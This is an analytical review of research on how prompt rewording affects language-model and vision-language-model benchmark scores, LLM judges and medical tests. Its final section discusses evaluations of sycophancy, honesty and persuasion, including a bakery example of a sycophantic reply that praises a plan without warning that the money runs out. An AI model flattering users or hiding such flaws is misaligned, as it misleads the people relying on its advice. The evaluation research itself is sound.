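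Careful scoring rules seem to work in place of a judge when answers are regular enough to write rules for. For MATH, a set of competition problems, Hua and colleagues used a parser that simplifies expressions and checks whether two are equivalent. Model rankings were about as stable across templates with the parser (mean correlation 0.959) as with the judge (0.965).

The use of newer models does not fully explain the smaller spread in scores either. The scores of Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older model, had a standard deviation of 14.1 points under the rigid scoring and 1.8 under the judge, and their average rose from 37% to 56%.

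However, the multiple-choice comparison changes the task as well as the scoring. Log-likelihood scoring ranks fixed continuations, while the judge scores a reply that the model has written. Log-likelihood scoring also needs token probabilities, which most commercial providers hide, so the paper's most striking contrast concerns a method that outside testers of commercial models mostly can't use. These testers face a similar problem with the rule used to extract an answer from the model's reply.

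### What the judge did not remove

The judge made rankings more stable, but by amounts that varied widely across benchmarks. The table gives the mean rank correlation between templates for the four open models, followed by the share of questions that Gemma-2 got either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, log-likelihood | Rank correlation, LLM judge | Same result under all 12 templates |
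|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |

With four models, swapping two neighbours gives a rank correlation of 0.8, and moving one model by two places gives 0.4. A mean of 0.50 on GPQA therefore means that the order still changes a lot between templates. Hua and colleagues also report 0.90 for GPQA with all seven models, but the three added models are commercial. If they score well above the four open models, they will stay on top whatever the template, which raises the correlation without making the order of the open models more certain.

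The last column comes from a human check. Three students marked a model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under every template, making 10,800 judgements. They agreed closely with the LLM judge on the multiple-choice benchmarks, which is good evidence that the judge was not missing errors there. But on nearly half the GPQA questions, Gemma-2 was right under some templates and wrong under others.

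With fifty questions, that 52% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, and every extra template gives a result another chance to flip. Even so, the model seems sensitive to wording. The average hardly showed this because gains and losses largely cancelled out. Sadrieh found something similar in four models, where the interaction between template and example accounted for 54% of per-example variability on average, and for more than 70% on some tasks.

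Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity may be more an artefact of evaluation than a flaw in the models. Their data support this for average scores on clean prompts. Their multiple-choice templates changed the instruction, the option labels and the requested answer format, but not the question. Lior and colleagues, publishing at the same conference, concluded nearly the opposite, reporting substantial sensitivity in GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

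### Messier prompts

*Brittlebench* tests a much wider range of changes. Romanou and colleagues applied 15 kinds of alteration, in four groups, to six multiple-choice benchmarks. Word-level noise includes typos, deleted function words and stray spaces. Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt. Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase. The last group consists of ordinary paraphrases by GPT-4o. In the check of meaning described earlier, the team found that very few altered questions had lost something essential.

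The table shows how many accuracy points some of the models lost under the most harmful alteration in each group, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model | Word-level noise | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
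| Llama 3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The paper's headline figure, an average drop of up to about 21%, appears to come from the bottom row, where quotation marks lowered the smallest Llama model's accuracy from 43.5% to 21.9%. No other model in the table lost as much in any group.

The table reports only the worst result in each group, which puts the word-level group at a disadvantage because it contains six alterations and the other groups three each. But the gap for Claude Opus 4.5 is too wide for that to explain. Typos lowered its score by 4.3 points and deleted function words by 4.6, while the effects of the three kinds of paraphrase ranged from a 0.4-point loss to a 0.1-point gain. Its largest loss came from an alteration that inserts one to ten spaces after each character with a probability of one in ten. Few people type like that, although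 badly converted documents can look similar.

A single alteration also changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This counts any change, including swaps between nearly tied models, and some of those swaps may be chance because each prompt was run only once. Rank correlations better show how much the order changed. They were lowest for line breaks (0.63) and quotation marks (0.67), and highest for spaces around punctuation (0.91). Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of six gives a correlation of 0.94, so even the mildest alteration changed the ranking by slightly more than that on average.

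Paraphrases lowered scores far less than typos did, but their rank correlations, between 0.84 and 0.89, were only slightly higher than the 0.82 for typos. When models have similar scores, a change of half a point can reorder them.

Romanou and colleagues estimated upper bounds on the prompt's share of variance. These reached about half, and were largest on MMLU and GPQA and smaller on ARC. Hua and colleagues' human check also found far more flipping on GPQA than on ARC. The two teams used different models, alterations and scoring, so their agreement is some of the better evidence that the instability is real.

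### How far the two papers fit together

The two papers' results mostly agree for clean paraphrases. The worst paraphrase lowered the scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and all six open-weight models by 1.2 points or less on average. Drops this small are consistent with Hua and colleagues' judged scores and with the 1.4-point range that Messing found across four wordings of MMLU.

GPT-5 is the exception, losing 5.7 points. Romanou and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning and describe the results as a lower bound on its performance. The pattern is also strange, since extra spaces around punctuation lowered GPT-5's score by 3.7 points and Claude's by only 0.2, while padding barely affected GPT-5. The confidence interval for its paraphrase loss, which reflects differences between the six benchmarks, runs from 0.7 to 12.4 points. Without repeated runs, it is hard to know how much of this is a response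 to wording. The results are also a poor guide to GPT-6 Astra, which always reasons.

Hua and colleagues' objection seems strongest for padding. *Brittlebench* gives no credit for an answer outside the required tag. When the prompt also contained worked examples, quotation marks lowered Llama 3.1-8B's score to 10.7%, while guessing among four or five options would score 20 to 25%. A model that was merely confused should do about as well as guessing, so many of Llama's replies probably contained no answer that the program could read.

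Unreadable replies may also account for some of the loss from word-level noise. When Romanou and colleagues excluded them in their analysis of reasoning, typos, deleted function words and extra spaces lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 2.8 points without step-by-step reasoning, compared with an average of 5.1 points for the same three alterations in the main results. The comparison is rough, because the two analyses weight the benchmarks differently and may not use the same prompts, but it suggests that unreadable replies explain part of the drop and that a real loss of a few points remains.

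The papers can be partly reconciled. Strong models handle clean rewording well on average but do worse on badly damaged text, and strict scoring exaggerates some of the differences. However, answers to individual questions still flip, and GPT-5's result remains unexplained.

Strict scoring is sometimes appropriate. On HumanEval, where a model must complete Python code that passes tests, word-level noise cut Llama 3.3-70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models copied broken words from the prompt into their code, producing lines such as "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)". A lenient judge might see that the logic was sound, but the code would still not run. Similarly, if a company's software reads only what is inside the answer tag, an answer outside the tag is a failure for that company. Testers measuring a model's knowledge should score such replies differently from testers checking whether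 a product will work, and reporting unreadable replies separately serves both.

### Whether reasoning helps

Romanou and colleagues tested whether step-by-step reasoning helps a model recover from typos. They ran Claude Opus 4.5 with and without reasoning on 83,870 questions, some clean and some with word-level noise. Reasoning improved accuracy overall, correcting 3,413 wrong answers but introducing errors on 1,454 questions that the model answered correctly without it.

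Reasoning improved robustness much less. Noise lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 89.2% without reasoning and from 93.0% to 90.6% with it. Reasoning reduced the loss from 2.8 points to 2.4, a difference that is statistically significant but would matter little in practice.

The proposed explanation is that noise also damages the reasoning. GPT-5, acting as a judge, rated the reasoning about two points lower out of 100 on noisy prompts, and higher-rated reasoning more often led to the right answer. This second finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because the judge's instructions included the correct answer. The researchers had removed the model's final answer and told the judge to ignore correctness, but the judge could still detect when the reasoning led to a different answer, so its ratings may partly measure accuracy.

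Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 are the newest models in *Brittlebench*, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger ones. Reasoning helped one 2025 model slightly, but it may help newer models more.

### When the new wording asks something else

Unlike Hua and colleagues, Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025) reworded the questions themselves in *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*. They took 11,469 trivia and general-knowledge questions, had two small open models write nine rewordings of each, and tested both models on the results. Some questions that both models got wrong in the original wording became answerable when reworded. Rewordings closer to the original were more likely to get a correct answer.

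Predicting which wordings would fail was difficult. When prompted to predict whether they could answer a trivia question, the models were right about half the time. A trained text classifier was right about 66% of the time.

But rewording can easily change a question, as one of the paper's own examples shows. The original question is at which city the Blue and White Niles meet, and the reworded one is at which "geographical location" they meet. The answer key gives Khartoum for both. "Their confluence in Sudan" would be a poor answer to the first question but a reasonable one to the second. If that reply to the second question is marked wrong, the experiment counts it as prompt sensitivity, even though the model has only answered a looser question.

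Such slips are harder to spot in medicine and could matter more. Alkaeed tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three medical models on 100 questions from MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, then replaced medical terms with synonyms or, separately, changed the sentence structure. The "response rate" (the share of valid responses) fell from 98–99% on the original questions to about 96% with synonyms and 93–95% with new sentence structures.

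Alkaeed concludes that minor changes of phrasing can produce harmful medical output, but the figures support a more modest claim, since a fall from 99% to 94% is five questions in a hundred, on models that are now old. The paper's conclusion also calls the measure accuracy, though a valid response need not be correct. The paper lists "stethoscope" as a synonym for "auscultation", but auscultation means listening to the body, and a stethoscope is the instrument a doctor uses to do it.

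One worked example in the paper describes a patient with a chronic cough and asks for the diagnosis in a fixed JSON format that other programs can read. After the prompt's vocabulary was changed, the model still gave the correct diagnosis but used the wrong labels in its output. After the sentence structure was changed, it gave a different and wrong diagnosis. A strict scoring program might mark both replies as failures, although a doctor would care far more about the wrong diagnosis.

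The largest of these experiments, *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026), moves further from simple rewording. It took 12,000 instructions for tasks such as coding, creative writing and mathematics, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write ten variants of each, making 132,000 prompts including the originals. The variants came in five styles: restructured sentences, irrelevant background, a change of tone, vaguer phrasing, and typos with messy layout. A single model, Qwen-plus, answered all the prompts, and another, Grok-4-fast, scored the answers from 1 to 100.

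Instructions with higher average scores also had more stable scores. The fitted line was

$$\text{mean score} = 93.60 - 1.083 \times \text{standard deviation},$$

and it explained 70% of the variation in average scores. The paper calls this a scaling law. Much of it could be arithmetic. If ten of the 11 answers to an instruction score 90 and one scores 30, the single failure pulls the mean down to 84.5 and pushes the standard deviation up from 0 to 18. On a scale that stops at 100, a group of answers with a very high average also has little room to vary.

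The scoring itself adds some spread. The scoring instructions required Grok-4-fast to give different scores to answers that differed even subtly, and to use the whole scale. Eleven answers of nearly equal quality would therefore receive a range of scores. Grok-4-fast also compared every answer with the original instruction, so an answer that suited a vaguer variant could score lower for missing a requirement that the variant had softened.

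Xie and colleagues also built a program that rewrites prompts with technical terms and explicit directions. On coding tasks, it raised the average mark from 77 to 83 and cut the standard deviation from 13.0 to 7.7. On creative writing, it halved the standard deviation but lowered the average from 79 to 73. These results are useful to someone writing a prompt, but they are harder to interpret as evidence about wording, because the program also narrows the task, and answers vary less when fewer are acceptable. In the paper's example, the program turns a request for a function that sorts a list into one that names a particular sorting method, QuickSort.

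### The judge's own sensitivity

Using an LLM judge to remove scoring artefacts helps only if the judge is consistent. The judge also works from a prompt, and rewording that prompt can change its verdict.

In *JudgeSense*, a direct response to Hua and colleagues, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measured how consistently language models judge text when their instructions are reworded. They gave 25 judges from six providers 880 items from datasets with human labels. The judges had to say whether a statement was true, rate the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, choose the more relevant of two passages, or choose the better of two responses. Each item came with two instructions that asked for the same decision in different words. Their Judge Sensitivity Score (JSS) is the share of items on which a judge gave the same verdict under both wordings.

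They also sent each prompt twice without changing it, and subtracted the judge's agreement with itself:

$$\Delta\text{JSS} = \text{JSS}_{\text{reworded}} - \text{JSS}_{\text{repeated}}.$$

Suppose a judge gives the same verdict on 98% of repeats and 93% of rewordings. Rewording has lowered agreement by five points. A second judge might manage only 70% on repeats and 68% on rewordings. The drop is only two points because its verdicts are already so erratic that rewording can't lower agreement much further. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret results where a judge gives the same verdict on fewer than 90% of repeats. When they ran a judge inside agent software instead of calling it directly, the apparent effect of wording shrank because the judge's verdicts on repeats had become much less consistent.

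Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them the effect passed the threshold the team had set for practical importance. The effect was largest on the task of rating coherence, at about three times that of the next task. Within a model family, size did not predict stability.

An earlier version of the benchmark contained a design error that could be mistaken for prompt sensitivity. One of its instructions for judging factual accuracy reversed the meaning of the answers, so a consistent judge appeared to contradict itself. The team withdrew that version and rebuilt the benchmark. *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (2026) reverses the question on purpose and gives an example of a judge that answers "Yes" to both a question and its negation. This is a real contradiction, but it differs from disagreement between paraphrases because a question and its negation should get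 opposite answers.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a larger effect from a much smaller test. Two judging prompts led to the same majority verdict on eight of ten questions for GPT-4o-mini and seven of ten for GPT-4.1-mini, with 20 trials of each. Taking the majority removes much of the run-to-run variation. But one prompt also asked the judge to work step by step, which is more than a change of wording, and ten questions are too few for a reliable percentage.

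None of this overturns the multiple-choice results in *Flaw or Artifact?*. That paper's judge was given the correct answer and only had to decide whether a reply matched it. This is much easier than rating coherence, and none of the four tasks in *JudgeSense* resembles it. Chance-corrected agreement between the judge and the students was at least 0.98 on all three multiple-choice benchmarks. On NarrativeQA it was 0.67, about the same as the students' agreement with one another, so a judge's verdicts on free text deserve more caution.

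The choice of judge could still matter in particular cases. When Hua and colleagues repeated their ARC-Challenge analysis with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, most of the figures hardly changed. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, however, the standard deviation across templates was 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini judged its answers and 2.0 points when Gemini judged them itself. The answers were the same both times, so the difference came from the judge.

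### What rewording experiments can establish

A rewording experiment can establish that a set of wordings changed a model's score, and by how much, if it has repeated runs, a checked answer key and a scoring rule that can parse the replies. The result applies to those wordings and others like them. Language models write most of the paraphrases, which may make the test too easy. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's paraphrases could standardise the language or suit models biased towards machine-written text. Llama 3.1-8B scored 1.8 to 3.2 points higher on the paraphrased questions than on the originals. Paraphrases by a wide range of people might be harder for models.

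The design provides little evidence about causes. Razavi and colleagues suspect that models do better on wordings close to the original because they saw those questions in training. This is plausible, but a reworded question can also be less clear or less like ordinary English, and either would also lower the score. Separating these explanations requires different experiments, either on the model's internals or with inputs that change one source of information at a time.

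The dispute over scoring should be easier to settle. Hua and colleagues compared strict and lenient scoring on clean prompts, while Romanou and colleagues tested noisy prompts mainly with strict scoring. Someone needs to score the same replies to noisy prompts both ways. If Romanou and colleagues kept the replies from their roughly 1,800 test runs, a judge could rescore them without new calls to the models under test.

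## Rewording experiments on vision-language models

A vision-language model answers from a picture as well as a question, so a tester can vary more without changing the meaning of a test item. In the mug example, the tester can still reword the question, but can also crop away some empty table, shrink the photograph, tilt it a few degrees or save it as a more compressed file. The tester can also rearrange the parts, for instance by putting the photograph after the question or labelling the options 1 to 4 instead of A to D. None of these changes affects the correct answer, which is that the mug is to the left of the book.

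Other image changes look just as harmless but alter the answer. Mirroring the photograph moves the mug to the right of the book, and a quarter turn clockwise puts it above the book. Neither change would affect the answer if the question were "What colour is the mug?" Whether an image change preserves meaning depends on the question, so a tester can't approve a list of image changes once and apply it to every item.

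The size of the change also matters, because compression does no harm until it destroys the detail that the question is about. Some test images already lack that detail. In *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, DatologyAI (2026) cleaned up 33 existing datasets to make a suite called DatBench. It discarded 42% of the spatial reasoning items, mainly because the image resolution was too low to support an answer.

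### Changing the words and the picture

In *PARC*, Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested both text and image changes on 22 open-weight models from seven families. In six of their seven datasets, each item has two photographs side by side, a question such as which animal has longer fur, and the options "Left" and "Right". The seventh, MMBench, contains general questions about single images.

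The researchers made 11 kinds of change to the questions and images. Six should not change the answer: turning the question into an instruction, shortening it, making it wordier, blurring the image, brightening it, and rotating it by 90 degrees. The other five should change the answer: adding "not" to the question, substituting an antonym, replacing "more" with "less", swapping the two photographs, and replacing the correct photograph with one that no longer fits.

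Their measure of sensitivity is consistency. For a change that preserves the answer, this is per-item agreement between the original and the changed prompt. For a change that should alter the answer, it is the share of items on which the model answers differently. Because guessing between two options would produce agreement half the time, they rescale each score $s$ against the score expected from guessing:

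$$s_{\text{calib}} = \frac{s - s_{\text{rand}}}{1 - s_{\text{rand}}} \quad \text{when } s \ge s_{\text{rand}}.$$

A model that gives the same answer on 80% of two-option items scores (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.6. A score of 0 means no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The rescaling also allows fair comparisons between a question and its negation, which can be easier to guess. For example, "Which object is not red?" can have two right answers out of three.

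The table gives average rescaled scores across all 22 models for the changes that should make no difference.

| Change | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | – |
| Instruction instead of question | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Shorter question | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Wordier question | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Blurred image | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| Brightened image | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Rotated image | 0.44 | 0.67 |

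On a two-option question, the fall from 0.49 to 0.42 for wordier questions is equivalent to a drop from about 75% correct to 71%. Making the question wordier changed about one answer in four on two of the datasets, but gains and losses partly cancelled out, as with text-only models.

Schmalfuss and colleagues conclude that models are about as vulnerable to image changes as to text changes. The averages are similar, but there is no common scale for comparing the two kinds of change. Slightly stronger brightening would have given a different result, and enough brightening washes out detail that a person would need. Rotation was the most damaging of the three image changes on MMBench, but if any of the benchmark's questions ask about left and right, a quarter turn changes their correct answers. *PARC* doesn't cover cropping, scaling or compression, although a picture often goes through all three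 on its way from a phone to a model.

Consistency fell most under changes that should alter the answer, to 0.09 with antonyms and to zero when the correct photograph was replaced. Schmalfuss and colleagues say models are most sensitive to this kind of variation, but under the strict definition of prompt sensitivity the result is closer to insensitivity. On one dataset of indoor scenes, the models responded too little to the wording, keeping their original answer about two-thirds of the time when an antonym reversed the question.

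This affects the ranking of models, which averages over both kinds of change. The InternVL2 family scored highest, led by its 40-billion-parameter version with a consistency of 0.71. A version of CogVLM specialised in locating objects (0.02) and the original Qwen-VL (0.14) scored lowest. Across families, a model's family predicted its consistency better than its size did, although larger models did better within a family, and the smallest InternVL2 scored only 0.31.

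*PARC* also ranks models by a second measure, reliability, which for two-option questions is

$$\text{rel} = (2\cdot\text{acc} - 1)\cdot\text{cert}.$$

Here acc is accuracy, and cert is 1 when the model's probabilities leave only one likely answer and 0 when they rule out no answer. This measure mixes stability with ability. A model that always answers "Left" is perfectly stable under rewording, but gets half the items right and so has a reliability of zero. The measure also requires token probabilities, which outside testers seldom have.

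Schmalfuss and colleagues suggest that training data explains the differences between model families. Models trained on about ten million carefully selected examples were more reliable than some trained on over a billion examples, mostly collected from the web with little cleaning. This explanation is tentative and needs further testing, because the comparison covers only a few families that also differ in other ways.

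### Do proprietary models react more to wording?

All the models in *PARC* have public weights. Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025), in *Promptception*, compared eight open models with two proprietary ones, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They kept the questions, answer options and images the same and varied the surrounding instructions and layout in 61 ways. They tested the models on MMStar (single images), MMMU-Pro (exam questions, some with several images) and MVBench (video).

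They sorted the 61 prompts into 15 categories, such as poor grammar, role-play and penalties for mistakes, and measured how much each model's accuracy varied within each category. The median standard deviation over all models and categories was 0.78 points. The proprietary models were above this median in every category, but only six categories had at least five of the eight open models above it. They attribute the difference to proprietary models having had more training in following instructions, which makes them respond more to what a prompt asks.

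If that is right, these models should react strongly when a prompt changes the task and hardly at all when it changes only the wording. The results fit the first half of this prediction well. GPT-4o and Gemini did better when the prompt left room for reasoning and worse when it allowed only a letter as the answer. Telling the models to act as a careless student who makes frequent mistakes halved the proprietary models' accuracy relative to the baseline, as expected of models that follow instructions. But because this prompt changes the task, the result is weak evidence about sensitivity to equivalent wordings.

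Ismithdeen and colleagues report contradictory results on whether poor grammar and layout affect proprietary models. They report that poor grammar, odd capitals and complex layouts such as JSON lowered the open models' scores but left the proprietary models unaffected. However, they also report above-threshold variation for the proprietary models in every category, including poor grammar and layout.

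The open and proprietary models didn't get quite the same test. Some prompts specified one answer form for open models and another for proprietary models, because earlier results had shown that each group preferred a different form. When averaging the effect of each prompt, the team also left out cases where an open model fell below 80% of its baseline accuracy, treating them as extreme cases specific to one model, but kept the halved score of the proprietary models. Both choices make it harder to attribute the difference between the groups to the models themselves.

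Some open models' scores varied considerably with the prompt. The smallest, InternVL2.5-1B, scored 50.0% on MMStar with the baseline prompt but averaged 43.6% across all prompts, after removing the highest and lowest tenth of scores. Among proprietary models, the largest gap between the baseline score and this average was 4.3 points, for GPT-4o on MMMU-Pro, where the average was higher than the baseline.

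The study can't isolate instruction-following as the cause because it includes only two proprietary models, which also differ from the open ones in size and training. A better test would measure how well each model follows instructions on a separate task, then check whether that predicts its sensitivity. Comparing versions of one model before and after instruction training would be better still. The explanation is plausible for prompts that ask for different behaviour, but it hasn't been tested for paraphrases. Prompts that let a model reason before answering may also help less with models that always reason.

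### Answer options and answer format

*DARE* (Sterz, Pfeiffer and Vulić, 2025) separately varied four parts of a multiple-choice prompt on one set of questions: the wording of the instructions, the answer options, the output format and the number of correct answers. The questions cover counting, spatial order, common sense, culture and mistakes that earlier models had made when describing images. It tested GPT-4, Gemini Flash and two open models, LLaVA 1.6 and Idefics2.

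The effect of wording depended heavily on the output format. Across three wordings of the instructions, the standard deviation of LLaVA's accuracy on counting questions was 4 points when the testers took the most probable letter, 8 when the model wrote the letter, and 20 when it had to reply in JSON. Three wordings is a small sample, but the fivefold difference suggests that much of the apparent sensitivity came from the format. Idefics2 scored between 47% and 79% when it replied with a letter and 0% in JSON. The zero was due to formatting errors, so it doesn't measure how well the model interpreted the pictures.

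To test the effect of answer options, Sterz and colleagues gave each question three different sets of options and counted it as correct only if the model got all three versions right. On counting questions, the correct number stayed the same, though its phrasing could change from "3" to "there are 3". LLaVA's score fell by as much as 33.6 points.

Requiring three right answers lowers a score even if the options have no systematic effect, so the size of the drop needs a baseline. If each of LLaVA's answers independently had its original 45.2% chance of being right, it would get all three right 0.452³ = 9.2% of the time. Its actual score was 11.6%, so getting a counting question right with one set of options barely predicted whether LLaVA would get it right with another. Gemini was more consistent, falling from 57.2% to 36.4%, when independent answers would have given about 19%.

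Allowing any number of correct options, including none, changes the task itself, not just its wording, and makes it harder. The chance of guessing right falls from 25% to 6.25%, and people also found this version harder.

DatologyAI went further and removed the answer options. On AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, it had 27 small open models answer in their own words and used an LLM judge to compare each reply with the correct answer. Average accuracy fell from 77.6% to 40.5%. (The paper's abstract mentions drops of up to 35%, but this average drop is 37 points.) DatologyAI reports that stronger models lost less, although the best one still lost nearly 35 points.

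Being unable to guess from a list of options explains only a small part of this. If a model can answer a share $k$ of the questions without guessing and guesses among four options on the rest, its accuracy is $k + (1-k)/4$. An accuracy of 77.6% then implies that $k$ is about 70%, still far above 40.5%. Options also help when a model has only partly learned an answer, and they show what kind of answer the tester wants. Without them, a model could reply that the mug is "next to" the book, which is true but doesn't match "left".

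Removing the options therefore takes away information and changes the task, so the drop shouldn't count as prompt sensitivity. It is a good reason not to treat a multiple-choice score as a measure of how well a model answers open questions, which is DatologyAI's main point. If one team reports a multiple-choice score and another an open-answer score on the same dataset, the format alone could produce a gap much larger than any paraphrase effect in these studies.

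When a question needs its options, as with "Which of the following...", DatologyAI instead rotates their order, which does preserve meaning, and gives credit only if the model is right every time. Models that scored 20 to 30% in the ordinary format fell to near zero, as expected if they were mostly guessing, because a random guesser gets all four rotations of a four-option question right once in 256 tries.

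### Two medical tests

In specialist fields, experts can check more strictly whether two wordings mean the same thing. Cheng, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *PathLang*, kept a set of microscope slides fixed and varied only the wording of each diagnosis, using nine descriptions. For example, "metastatic carcinoma involving lymph node" became "nodal metastatic carcinoma". Six certified pathologists drafted and reviewed the texts. They replaced "metastatic breast carcinoma in lymph node" with a version that doesn't mention the breast, because the primary site couldn't be verified, a problem that a tester without medical training would probably have missed.

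Each of the nine models in the study converts the slide and every candidate description into lists of numbers, then picks the description whose numbers are most similar to the slide's instead of writing an answer. There is no sampling step, so there is no run-to-run variation that could be mistaken for the effect of wording.

The wording greatly affected scores. When assigning lymph-node slides to one of four stages, the model KEEP scored between 57% and 67% with four of the wordings and 12% with the fifth. When judging whether slides showed metastasis, QuiltNet scored 40.2% with two wordings and 59.8% with another.

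Those last two figures add up to exactly 100%, as one would expect if QuiltNet gave every slide the same label and the wording only determined which one. KEEP's case looks similar. With the standard wording, its accuracy was 60.5%, but its scores separated the four stages hardly better than chance (0.523, where 0.5 is chance). So the rewording probably shifted predictions from one class to another in a model that could barely tell the classes apart to begin with.

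Averaging the nine descriptions did not reliably fix the problem either. On the four-stage task, it more than doubled one model's accuracy and cut another's by 72%. Cheng and colleagues exclude models that generate text, so these results don't carry over to chat assistants. But they illustrate a general risk that the largest wording effects may appear on items where the model is close to guessing.

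Güzel, Özenbaş and Saravi (2026), in *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment*, asked three more recent commercial models, GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to find tubes and catheters in chest X-rays. They compared three prompts on 103 cases: their main prompt, one that added step-by-step reasoning, and a short one that dropped the detailed rules.

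GPT-4o found between 24% and 85% of feeding tubes, depending on which of the three prompts was used. Claude found 54% to 73%, and Gemini 47% to 59%. These detection rates don't count false alarms. A prompt that makes a model more likely to report a tube will raise its detection rate, but may also lead to more false alarms.

In a separate test, Güzel and colleagues ran the main prompt three times on 50 cases. They measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For feeding tubes, kappa was 0.79 for Claude, 0.38 for Gemini and 0.20 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o often gave different answers when given the same X-ray and the same prompt.

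The prompt comparison apparently used one run per prompt, so some of the differences between prompts could be due to chance. If only 20 of the 103 patients had a feeding tube, the detection rate could typically vary by about 16 points (one standard error) between two runs. GPT-4o's 61-point range is far too wide for chance to explain, so the prompt clearly mattered, but chance could account for all of Gemini's 12-point range.

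The three prompts also differ in content. The main one tells the model to search carefully for each device and to classify anything visible, while the short one leaves out such rules. This makes the study more useful to a hospital choosing a prompt than to someone measuring the effect of paraphrase. Even the main comparison used slightly different instructions for each model. GPT-4o received a system message telling it not to refuse, while Claude received no system message and declined some images because they were medical files. Because the results depend so much on the model, they may not hold for newer ones.

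### Whether the model used the picture

These stability scores don't measure whether a model used the image. A model that didn't use it would give the same answer after any blur, crop or rotation, and so get a perfect consistency score for all of them. It could also score well on accuracy. DatologyAI found that models could answer over 70% of the general visual questions it collected, such as what colour a toilet is, from the text alone. That figure includes questions that only some of the 27 models it used got right, so a single model would score lower without the images.

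*Promptception* reduces this problem to some extent by using MMStar and MMMU-Pro, which were designed to exclude questions that a model can answer from the text alone. *PARC* provides a partial check by swapping the two photographs, because a model that ignored both would choose the same side before and after the swap. On average, the models switched sides in about 73% of pairs, so the pictures clearly had some influence. In the other 27%, the models chose the same side both times, and therefore a different photograph.

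A changed answer is therefore more informative than an unchanged one. If only the image is changed and the model's answer changes more than it varies between repeated runs, the image must have affected the output. If the answer stays the same, the model may have recognised the mug in both versions or never used the photograph. To tell these apart, a tester has to change the picture in a way that should change the answer.

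## Rewording tests of honesty, sycophancy and expressed values

A tester who rewords a factual question can use the answer key to check that the meaning hasn't changed. Tests of behaviours such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, have no such key. A new tone or framing can also change what a good reply would be, so a model may be right to answer differently.

Suppose someone writes: "I'm leaving my job to open a bakery. I have £20,000, it will cost £6,000 a month to run, and I expect no income for six months. Is this a good plan?" The money runs out in the fourth month, and a reply that praises the plan without mentioning this is sycophantic. A second version that only moves the question to the front should get the same reply, apart from run-to-run variation.

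A third version adds, "My last business failed and I still feel awful about it, so please be kind." The figures are the same, so a good reply should still mention the fourth month, but in a gentler tone. An LLM judge that treats bluntness as a sign of honesty will score the gentler reply as more sycophantic, even though the advice is the same.

The tester can avoid this by deciding beforehand which part of the reply must not change (here, the warning about money) and scoring it separately from the tone. That works for the bakery because the plan contains a factual flaw. But with a question like whether the rich pay too much tax, a tester can argue that two wordings are equivalent but can't prove it by pointing to a correct answer.

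### Fourteen models, seven base prompts

In July 2026, participants in ARENA, a training programme for AI safety research, spent five days testing how much rewording changes the results of this kind of evaluation. Their two main hypotheses were that more capable models would be less affected, and that deeper changes, such as a shift in sentiment, would have larger effects than typos or formatting.

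The study used three evaluations: MASK for honesty, APE for attempts to persuade, and a custom one for sycophancy. GPT-4o-mini wrote 26 variations of the base prompts, some of which made the same change to a greater or lesser degree. Fourteen models responded to the prompts. LLM judges rated honesty and persuasion as yes or no, and scored sycophancy between 0 and 1.

To afford repeats, the team used only two base prompts each for MASK and APE and three for sycophancy. They sent each base prompt 20 times and each variation four times. If every base prompt had all 26 variations, the total would be about 12,000 replies. The final run cost roughly $80.

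The results were noisy and supported neither hypothesis. Sensitivity did not clearly fall as capability rose, and deeper changes did not have consistently larger effects. A variation that made one model look worse on one evaluation often had no effect, or the opposite effect, on other models or evaluations. Many baseline scores were also close to 0 or 1, so they had little room to move in one direction.

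One consistent effect was that framing the request as hypothetical raised sycophancy scores, and raised them more in less capable models, although a few weak Llama models seem to account for much of that trend. In almost all the models, rewording changed sycophancy scores by more than repeating the baseline did. This was also true of honesty and persuasion scores in most models, but less clearly.

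The small number of base prompts limits what these results can show. A model's score on one variation of MASK is based on eight replies. If the model is dishonest about half the time, the difference from the baseline has a standard error of about 19 points, so a real change of 30 points could easily be mistaken for noise. The failure to confirm the hypotheses is therefore weak evidence against them.

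Averaging over 14 models makes the estimates more precise, but only for the same few prompts. The hypothetical framing had an effect on three requests, but this result can't show how the effect varies across the thousands of other things people ask for advice about. There is also some risk that the result is a false positive, since 26 variations and three evaluations allow 78 comparisons, and about four of those would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

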